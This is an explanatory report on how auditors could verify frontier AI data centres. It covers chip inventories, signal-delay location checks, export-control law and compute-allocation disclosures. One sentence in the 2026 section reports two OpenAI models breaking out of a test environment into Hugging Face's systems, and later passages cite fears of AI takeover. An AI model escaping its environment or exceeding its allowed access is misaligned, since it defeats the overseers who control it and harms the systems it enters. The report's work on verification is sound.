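# Auditing frontier AI data centres: methods, on-chip features and trials

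## What an audit of an AI data centre has to establish

A frontier data centre has enough AI chips to train or run the most capable AI models. In an audit, someone other than the data centre's owner checks which chips it holds and what those chips have computed. Audits are needed when a law or treaty limits that computing, because the party bound by the limit also controls the machines, the records and access to the site. The operator is the company or state that owns the data centre, and the auditor checks the operator's claims. (Many research papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier".) An auditor could be a national regulator, an international agency or, under a treaty between two powers, the other side's government.

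### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Analysts commonly measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Chips sit in servers, often eight to a server, next to ordinary processors that load programs and data onto them. Very fast links join the chips inside a server, and a network of cables and switches joins the servers, so that thousands of chips can work on one model and constantly swap intermediate results. The links to the outside world have much lower capacity. They carry users' requests in and answers out, along with data and finished models.

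*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, uses "cluster" for the computing equipment and "data centre" for the facility that hosts it, which may contain several clusters. The distinction matters because an auditor can visit the right data centre and still miss a cluster inside it.

A workload is a job that runs on the chips, and most workloads are either training or inference. Training makes or changes a model. The chips run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference runs a finished model without changing its weights, as when it answers a user's question. The two overlap in practice because much current training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task,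 a program scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to favour whatever scored well. Making the attempts is inference, so a cluster running this kind of training can look much of the time like one that serves customers.

The size of a workload is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and an auditor can estimate it from the model or from the hardware. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision usual in training, and reaches perhaps 40% of that in a real run. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, would do 10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) FLOP, which is also about 3 × 10²⁵. If the declared models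 needed much less computation than the chips could have done, either the chips stood idle or something else ran on them.

The proposals for audits concern work on that scale. Baker and colleagues consider only uses that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking smaller jobs would have to extend to minor clusters and even consumer hardware. They add that a practical threshold could be much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already using near that number in early 2025.

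### The rules an audit might check

Proposals for limits on AI differ a good deal in what they would have an auditor look for.

| Rule | What the auditor has to establish | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | How many FLOP went into each model | Declare one long run as several short, unrelated ones |
| Inference only | That no job changed a model's weights | Label a training run as service to customers |
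| Only approved models served | That the answers came from the approved weights | Swap in an altered model after approval |
| Agreed training code and data | That the run used the declared code and data and nothing else | Slip forbidden data into the declared set |
| Cap on the share of compute for research | What each job was for, and how much computing the site did in all | Book experiments as customer work |

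One agreement can combine several of these rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, sets a cap on training FLOP and restricts research. It relies on chip tracking and verification of chip use to check the cap, and on legal prohibitions and a mix of other verification methods to stop dangerous research. Baker and colleagues list a wider range of rules, including regular tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, a halt on any model whose risks nobody can manage, limits on military data, and a guarantee that a foreign partner promised access to a certain model really gets answers from that model. They argue that most of the work is the same under any rule, because the auditor has to find out which models, data and code the chips used, and can then run whatever test the rule calls for.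 On this view, a cap on training compute needs no special treatment, because the auditor can calculate the FLOP from the model's design and the amount of data.

A cap on research is harder to audit because it depends on what the work was for. A chip does the same arithmetic whether a model is writing code for a paying customer or for the company's own next model. The auditor would need to see the content of the job or have evidence of who ordered it.

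Some rules are also too fine-grained for the method to check. An auditor could check a requirement that covers 90% of a frontier model's training data, but perhaps not one that covers all of it, because adding a small amount of forbidden data takes very little computing. No audit can settle whether a given cap keeps dangerous models from appearing, and Baker and colleagues leave that question to the people who write the rules.

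### Four questions about the operator's declarations

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the operator first declares which large clusters it owns and what it did with them. The declaration of use, which is the sensitive one, would include model weights, training code, training and usage data, and supporting records such as intermediate results. Technical protections would let the auditor test this material without taking it away. The auditor then has to answer four questions, which follow a framework adapted from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear sites.

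1. Did the operator describe its declared work accurately? An operator might say that a cluster spent March training one model when it trained another. The check has to extend to inference and to non-AI jobs such as weather simulation, because a false label of any sort can cover a violation.
2. Does the declared work have the properties that the rule requires? An operator can be honest and still in breach. It may declare a deployment openly and hope that nobody notices a missing approval, or hand over a true copy of a dataset that contains forbidden biological sequences.
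3. Did the declared clusters also do work that the operator left out? To answer this, the auditor compares what the chips could have computed with what the declarations explain.
4. Do undeclared clusters exist? One might occupy a secret building or an unmarked hall of a known data centre. It might also consist of many small groups of chips in different places under a single controller.

If an operator has declared its work accurately, that work complies with the rule, and there is no other work or cluster, then the operator cannot have used large-scale computing to break the rule. This follows logically, so the only uncertainty is how well an auditor can establish each condition. The scheme counts chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are easy to hide.

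Baker and colleagues name six layers of verification, each of which could in principle address all four questions: security features on the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The three that depend on people could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and well-drilled workforce. Baker and colleagues judge that the three technical layers can be circumvented until engineers solve a long list of problems.

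An operator who wants to cheat needs to evade the audit on only one of the four questions, and will pick the one where discovery is least likely. Suppose an audit has a 95% chance of catching a false description, 90% for a forbidden property, 80% for hidden work at a declared site and 30% for a secret site. Its detection probability, the chance that it notices a violation, is then about 30%, and improving the other three checks would not raise it. Adding a second way to find secret sites would help, because two independent methods that each succeed 30% of the time will together succeed 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, though less often if one trick defeats both.

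The operator can also split a violation between a declared site and a secret one, with each part too small to attract notice. Baker and colleagues propose making each check more sensitive than the rule itself. For a rule about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, the search for hidden work at declared sites and the search for secret sites would each have to catch half that amount.

Finding a violation does not settle who is to blame. Many operators are cloud providers that rent their chips to others, so the violation may be a customer's. A company may also have acted with or without its government's knowledge. The working paper suggests a duty to report. A provider or host government ought to notice a violation on its own premises before an international auditor does, so a failure to report it counts against that provider or government.

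### Why it is harder to prove that nothing happened

Baker and colleagues allow an auditor to skip or simplify some of the four questions when an operator makes a narrow claim about something that did happen. For example, an operator that wants to show it trained a particular model on particular data can produce the records, and the auditor can repeat some of the work to see whether the results match. The auditor does not need to know what else the operator did that year or whether it has other sites.

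No record can directly show that the operator did *not* do something, such as train a model above a certain size. The auditor can support that claim only by accounting for what the site's computing capacity was used for instead. A site with 100,000 H100s, working at the same rate as in the earlier example, can do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the auditor can explain 90% of that, the remaining 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is still enough for the whole training run of the 500-billion-weight model. To exclude a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor would have to explain about 97% of the site's capacity and also show that the operator has no chips elsewhere.

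Some gaps in a record of chip use are innocent, because chips fail, wait for data or stand idle between jobs. In a crude record, an hour of idleness looks much the same as an hour of hidden work. Tolerating gaps avoids false alarms but gives the operator room to hide work. Audits also tend to rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which cannot distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

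Each year, as chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, the same percentage of unexplained computation can also produce a more capable model. Baker and colleagues conclude that no system of checks could enforce a fixed limit on capabilities indefinitely. They see such a system as useful for monitoring the newest capabilities while governments and companies prepare defences against them.

Testing the products a company sells to the public cannot replace an audit. Such tests miss anything the company keeps to itself and reveal little about how a model was made, and the operator may recognise the tester and behave differently. A rule that the operator must explain its computing can make it practical to check a claim that no forbidden run took place. In nuclear non-proliferation, a state that refuses to cooperate invites the presumption that it has something to hide, and an AI agreement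 could likewise define refusal as a violation. The auditor would then only have to find computing that the operator cannot or will not explain, rather than the forbidden run itself.

### The demand for verification in 2026

Between 2023 and 2025 only a handful of papers dealt explicitly with verification for frontier AI. In 2026 people inside the industry began to ask for it. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement came after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers asked the US government to support an international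 effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. That wording commits nobody to inspecting chips or data centres, and Nolan calls the letter careful and slightly vague. The experts she spoke to were more definite. They said that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the companies want a neutral party that can verify that all of them have slowed down.

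In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One, which he called key to verifiability, was to place outside evaluators in each company with access like an employee's. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments, where he mentioned "the challenges of verifying compliance". Evaluators on the premises could do much to establish whether a willing company describes its work accurately, but they are poorly placed to find a site that the company, or a foreign state, has never mentioned.

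In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to work on the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives its length as 14 days under Anthropic's own voluntary rule and 60 to 90 days in the proposed law. Compliance is awkward to audit because the auditor must establish that something did not happen, and because it depends on the purpose of inference jobs, which a FLOP count does not reveal. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also backs three bills in answer to the worry about Chinese competition. One of them, the Chip Security bill, involves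 hardware, but as a means of restraining a rival.

Between the two essays, on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being President Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and oversight by a committee of the board. As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers provides for counting chips or checking what they computed. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes only a vague reference to later laws or regulations.

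The United States and China agreed during Xi Jinping's state visit in late September to open a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical on both points and scheduled a further exchange for November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires either country to open a data centre to the other. The think tank IFP, in a report responding to the July statement, wants the US government to go further in the dialogue, and recommends that the two countries draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and start preparing measures to verify them.

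## Counting the chips and confirming where they are

Auditors looking for hidden work at a declared site start by counting its chips. The count also narrows the search for secret sites, because a chip that left the factory but isn't at any declared site must be somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides the job into two steps: auditors first locate the chips, either by checking the operator's report on site or by monitoring the factories, and then keep watch so that none can be moved unnoticed. Inspectors could begin immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. Remote checks through the chips themselves would avoid site visits, but they probably require chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

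### Inspecting a declared site

Before a visit, the operator would hand over an inventory that gives each chip's model, serial number, server and position in the hall. The auditor would then need to check the inventory against the equipment in both directions. Looking in the hall for a sample of the listed chips reveals chips that are missing and may be in use elsewhere. To find chips that the operator left off the list, the auditor picks servers on the floor and looks them up in the inventory. Reading serial numbers electronically as well as from the labels helps, since anyone can move a label.

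A sample is enough to find large discrepancies. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and 1% of the servers do not match the inventory. A random sample of 300 servers has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do not match (about 100 chips), the chance falls to 26%. The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample or shuffle servers between halls during the visit. The sample also covers only the rooms that the auditor enters, so the auditor needs building plans and the right to open any door. Operators of large sites make clerical errors, so they and the auditor would have to agree beforehand how many mismatches count as a finding.

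Seals and cameras can keep the count valid between visits. A tamper-evident seal carries a number and breaks when someone opens the rack. Technicians constantly replace failed parts, so the operator must be free to break a seal and log the reason. The auditor can then check the log against the camera footage. Scher and Thiergart think the cameras' main purpose is to ensure that declared chips do not leave the building. Cameras at doors and loading bays can do that without filming the racks.

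Repeat visits catch what seals and cameras miss if the operator cannot prepare for them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, criticises an American bill that lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among its options. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

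The inventory also has to match records from outside the site. The number of chips present should equal the number bought, minus those resold, scrapped or away for repair. The manufacturer's sales figures give the auditor a starting point that the operator does not control, but a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) explains. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that sending staff to follow each crate from the factory is costly and hard to do for millions of chips. A central register that every buyer and seller must update would be cheaper. Scrapped chips need particular care because an operator can write off a working chip and install it elsewhere. The auditor could ask to see dead chips before disposal, or have someone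 witness their destruction.

### Timing a chip's reply

An auditor can check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most about 100 km.

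Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Malacca, on the west coast of Malaysia. A server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip after 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 200 km of that city. A server in Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 300 km. The two cities are about 310 km apart, so the chip must be where circles with those radii overlap, an area roughly 190 km wide and 370 km long. A server in Jakarta gets a reply after 16 milliseconds, but its 1,600 km circle covers the whole overlap and so doesn't narrow the location further.

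Malacca is really only about 120 km from Kuala Lumpur and 200 km from Singapore. The circles are too large because cables take detours, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. The overlap contains Malacca but also part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra, so these readings cannot settle which country the chip is in. They do rule out China. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from both servers, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre. Against an operator able to build a radio link, a careful auditor would allow 150 km per millisecond, which still excludes Shenzhen.)

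A chip can delay its reply, but the reply cannot arrive sooner than the signal can travel. If the chip in Malacca waits 30 milliseconds before replying, both circles grow to more than 3,000 km and take in southern China. A slow reply may therefore come from a smuggled chip, a congested network or a deliberate pause. Delay can show that a chip is near a server but never that it is far from one, so only a quick reply from somewhere else can prove that a chip is not in a forbidden place.

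This limitation matters little for export controls, where an honest buyer wants to prove that the chips are where they should be. It matters more when an operator claims to have moved 20,000 chips out of a data centre to get below a cap. A lack of response from those chips wouldn't prove that they had left, so the auditor would need quick replies from servers near the chips' new site.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the AI policy think tank IAPS preferred signal delay to satellite positioning because delay is harder to fake, though much less precise. IAPS suggested that software alone could add the function to chips, and estimated that setting up such a scheme and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The main danger is that someone could steal a chip's key and use a decoy beside the server to respond in place of a chip on another continent. In *GPU Fingerprinting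 for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by physical quirks of the hardware, and re-identified up to 100% of them in small tests.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The fullest comparison so far comes from a 2026 report on smuggling by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which Feldgoise summarised in an interview with Tavenner. The researchers reviewed physical inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, inventory software, and ways of locating a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and locating chips by signal delay met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

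The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips physical inspection and signal delay would find per dollar. Physical inspection never found more than signal delay. They recommend that the US government at first accept any method that meets the four criteria, and treat inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious reading.

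Signal delay can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET, as cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip time and is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. An operator could move chips from a declared hall to a secret one across town without the servers detecting a change in delay.

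Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads, by flagging chips that are out of place, and to raise smugglers' costs. He thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the higher costs would deter. The amount of smuggling is also uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Indictments and press investigations have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Estimates of the total depend on how much smuggling the authorities miss, and Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether that is 50% or 90%.

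The cost result does not directly apply to a treaty between states. CSET's simulations measured how many diverted chips were found per dollar, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary with a state's resources, which might extract keys from chips it holds. Signal delay also works only for registered chips that can reply, while an inspector walking through a hall can find a rack of unregistered chips.

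### Fleet Intelligence and American law

The largest use of location checks so far is commercial. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and by the time of the announcement it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

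EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from signal delay and from data that the servers report about themselves. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and software, only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips such as the H100 therefore lack the strongest part of the check. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

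The tool depends on customers installing it and leaving it running. A buyer who plans to resell the chips would not connect them, so the useful signal is a chip that should report but does not. Someone then has to keep a list of such chips and visit the buyer. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that when Nvidia presented the tool in December 2025, the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips.

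The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but early in 2026 it decided to allow sales of one powerful model, the H200. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises this policy. Congress increased BIS's funding by 23% for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Commerce Department has also issued rules on remote access, covering customers who rent chips abroad rather than buy them.

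The main proposal on location is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The annual defence bill now includes it and two other bills on exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion.

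That version left the choice of mechanism to the department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options include facility inspections, signal-delay checks and company attestations. These differ greatly in strength, since an attestation may be little more than the company's word. The bill's supporters stress that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Fleet Intelligence runs on more than 100,000 chips, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for new chip models.

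Another objection is that a chip's location reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in a Singapore server may serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. That is a serious weakness in a tool for keeping computing power from China, but an auditor with a count of the chips has other ways to investigate what they computed, and needs the location check mainly to confirm that the count still holds.

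### Finding sites that nobody declared

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. It also needs transformers and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site with 10,000 needs 14 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. An operator could put it inside an industrial complex or a military base, where its power bill and roof would not look unusual. Auditors can use satellite images and grid data to decide which buildings to ask about, but only someone inside can confirm what a building contains.

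Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for buildings, because a secret project spread over many small data centres would have no large site to find. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and a handful of factories are easier to monitor than every warehouse in a country.

Public records already reveal some chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a company that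 had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. US authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such evidence can establish that chips went missing and roughly how many, but a gap in customs figures doesn't show where they are.

A secret data centre needs electricians, technicians and suppliers, any of whom could reveal its location. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and note that they have strong precedents.

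How complete the tracking has to be depends on the rule. For a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin that Baker and colleagues propose would require the auditor to find any secret capacity able to do half that much. At the working rate assumed earlier, 16,000 H100s could do 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is 0.8% of the chips in a country with the equivalent of 2 million H100s. An operator prepared to wait a year would need only 4,000 chips, or 0.2%. A register that covered 99% of the country's chips would therefore leave out enough for a violation. Scrapped chips could also be enough on their own. If operators write off 3% of their chips each year, that is 60,000 chips, almost four times as many as the 90-day run needs.

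The chips already smuggled into China are a bigger gap. If someone brought together 450,000 of them, with average performance equal to an H100's, they could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A treaty could require China to declare them, but their owners would have to admit to buying contraband and would probably want a promise of immunity first. On these figures, a new register could support a cap well above 10²⁷ FLOP sooner than a cap at 10²⁶.

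### Plan A and the charge of mass surveillance

The most ambitious recent scheme for tracking chips is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation to governments. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and both need to know where all the AI chips are so that neither has to trust the other. Scott Alexander lists the rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories, buyers and data centres must register and submit to inspections, and buyers need permission to resell chips. Data centres must also be very secure against cyber-attack. Those that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

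The plan exempts phones and laptops at first. Alexander reports its estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could enlist in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, the plan would tax it through tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if current growth continues. He adds that the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model and used specialised AI chips in different places rather than consumer devices.

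Several critics called the scheme an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that its rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and accept inspections, and most other people never notice. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. He points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration imposed comparable duties on chipmakers, including verifying customers' identities and having an outside laboratory test chips, with hardly any protest. He concedes that the plan has costs, including a possible tax on consumer hardware and a ban on training new models whose weights anyone can download.

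Alexander's reply is convincing for the sites the plan is mainly about. An inventory of H100s in a warehouse-sized building records nothing about anyone's private life, and a $40,000 chip is not a household item. The comparison with medicines is less reassuring about whether the tracking would work, because regulators can tolerate some pills leaking onto the street, whereas in the example above a leak of 1% of the chips is enough for a forbidden training run. Preventing a leak that small means inspecting smaller owners. Scher and Thiergart warn that a treaty may have to cover even relatively small data centres, since several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together. A register covering sites of that size would include many universities and ordinary companies, and it would grow as better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work.

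## Checking a company's own records of its computing

An auditor can learn from an inventory how much computing a company could have done, but not what it did. For that, the auditor can turn to the company's own records. Any company that shares thousands of chips among many teams has software to assign the jobs, and that software has to keep track of which job runs where. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote Plan A, proposed to build on such records with "verified compute allocation disclosures" (VCAD). Each AI company would regularly publish how it divided its computing between research, customers and other uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The procedure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

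Disclosure is the first half of their plan. In the second half, companies shift computing away from capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and towards customers and safety research. In the copy of the proposal on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

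Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs these records, even if the plan doesn't mention computing power. For example, if a company has to wait before using a new model in its own research, the auditor must know about all the company's jobs to be sure that none of them runs the model early. The same is true of a rule about safeguards, because a company could leave the safeguards off on chips that the auditor cannot see. Lifland also thinks that delaying large training runs works much better if research slows down too. Otherwise researchers keep finding better algorithms, which the company can apply all at once when the delay ends.

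### Logging the work and converting the chips

The company first logs every workload in a single database, measured in chip-hours (one chip for one hour). A research job's entry lists the person responsible, the type of chip, the time window, the code and the datasets. An inference entry lists the account that sent the request, the model used and the number of tokens. It also includes a transcript, unless the customer has a "zero data retention" contract, under which the company does not keep the text. The entry also shows whether the company later trains on the exchange. Programs that monitor the traffic for misuse get their own entries.

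Dean and Larsen illustrate the database with a few invented entries. In one, a researcher's training script uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In another, a customer's account uses 310 chip-hours on Google's TPU v7 chips for 41 million tokens. A misuse classifier also has an entry for 41 million tokens, which is what an auditor would expect if the classifier screened that customer's traffic.

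The entries also link to one another. A research job's entry links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents it started. An entry for internal inference links to the research jobs the model launched. An auditor could use these links to check a waiting period by finding every internal inference entry from a new model's first 60 days, say, and seeing whether any leads to a training run.

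An hour on a GB200 provides far more computing than an hour on an H100, so the company has to convert all its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. No single conversion rate is correct, because a newer chip may be several times as fast at arithmetic but have a smaller advantage in memory speed, which often matters more for inference. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 new chips and serves customers on 50,000 H100s. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67% of the company's computing, and if each counts as three, it takes 75%. A company under a cap would favour the lower rate. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their rates along with the results, so that outsiders can redo the calculation.

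Idle time has to be estimated separately because idle chips leave no jobs in the log. It includes breakdowns, new racks that have not started work, and "hot spares", which are chips held ready in case others fail. Logged jobs and idle time must together add up to the site's total chip-hours, which for 100,000 H100s is 33.6 million in a fortnight. If the company puts idle time at 7%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, a false figure could hide most of the 500-billion-weight model's training run over 90 days. An auditor would therefore want evidence that the chips were idle, such as repair tickets, delivery dates for new racks, or power readings from independent equipment.

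### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

The company then sorts the logged jobs into capabilities work and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also benefits safety. It consists mainly of experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports these activities. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

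A log entry may not show whether a job was safety work or capabilities work. In one of their invented entries, a researcher uses 12,400 chip-hours to run a script called "evals.py" with a dataset called "rl-envs-v2", which sounds like practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This would be safety work if the researcher wanted to know whether a model would lie to its users, but capabilities work if the aim was to choose between two training recipes. The code, the data and even the scores could be the same in both cases, so the auditor would have to ask what the team did with the results.

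A broad definition of capabilities work prevents a company from excusing a capabilities project by pointing to some benefit for safety. Taken literally, it would also cover a good deal of real safety research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a company that had to cut its capabilities work would have a reason to cut that research too. Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little, as long as the company cannot use its "non-capabilities" computing in ways that greatly improve capabilities. The auditor then has to judge how much a project improves capabilities as a side effect, which requires understanding the research about as well as the people doing it.

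Honest mistakes in sorting go in both directions and partly cancel out. Under a cap, however, a team that wanted more chips would soon learn which descriptions the classifier labels as safety work and use them for other work, which would push the errors in one direction.

An earlier proposal from the same group mostly avoids the problem. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies use, for instance, at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and 25% for "transparent" safety work. They would have to publish all the code and outputs from the transparent share, with limited exceptions. The auditor would then check only that the company had published the material, not whether it was about safety. A company would have little reason to develop a valuable new training method if its competitors could read about it, and outside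 researchers could spot an obvious abuse. But some safety work is dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help to make a weapon, and with more exceptions the auditor would more often have to judge what the work was for.

### An example disclosure and a test of one line

Dean and Larsen give two examples of what a company might publish, one without a slowdown and one with computing moved away from capabilities research.

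| Use of computing | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the exchanges then used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer exchanges used for training count towards capabilities, so the total for capabilities is 66% in the first case and 20% in the second. Dean and Larsen divide the company's own use of its models between capabilities and safety according to its purpose, rather than listing it separately.

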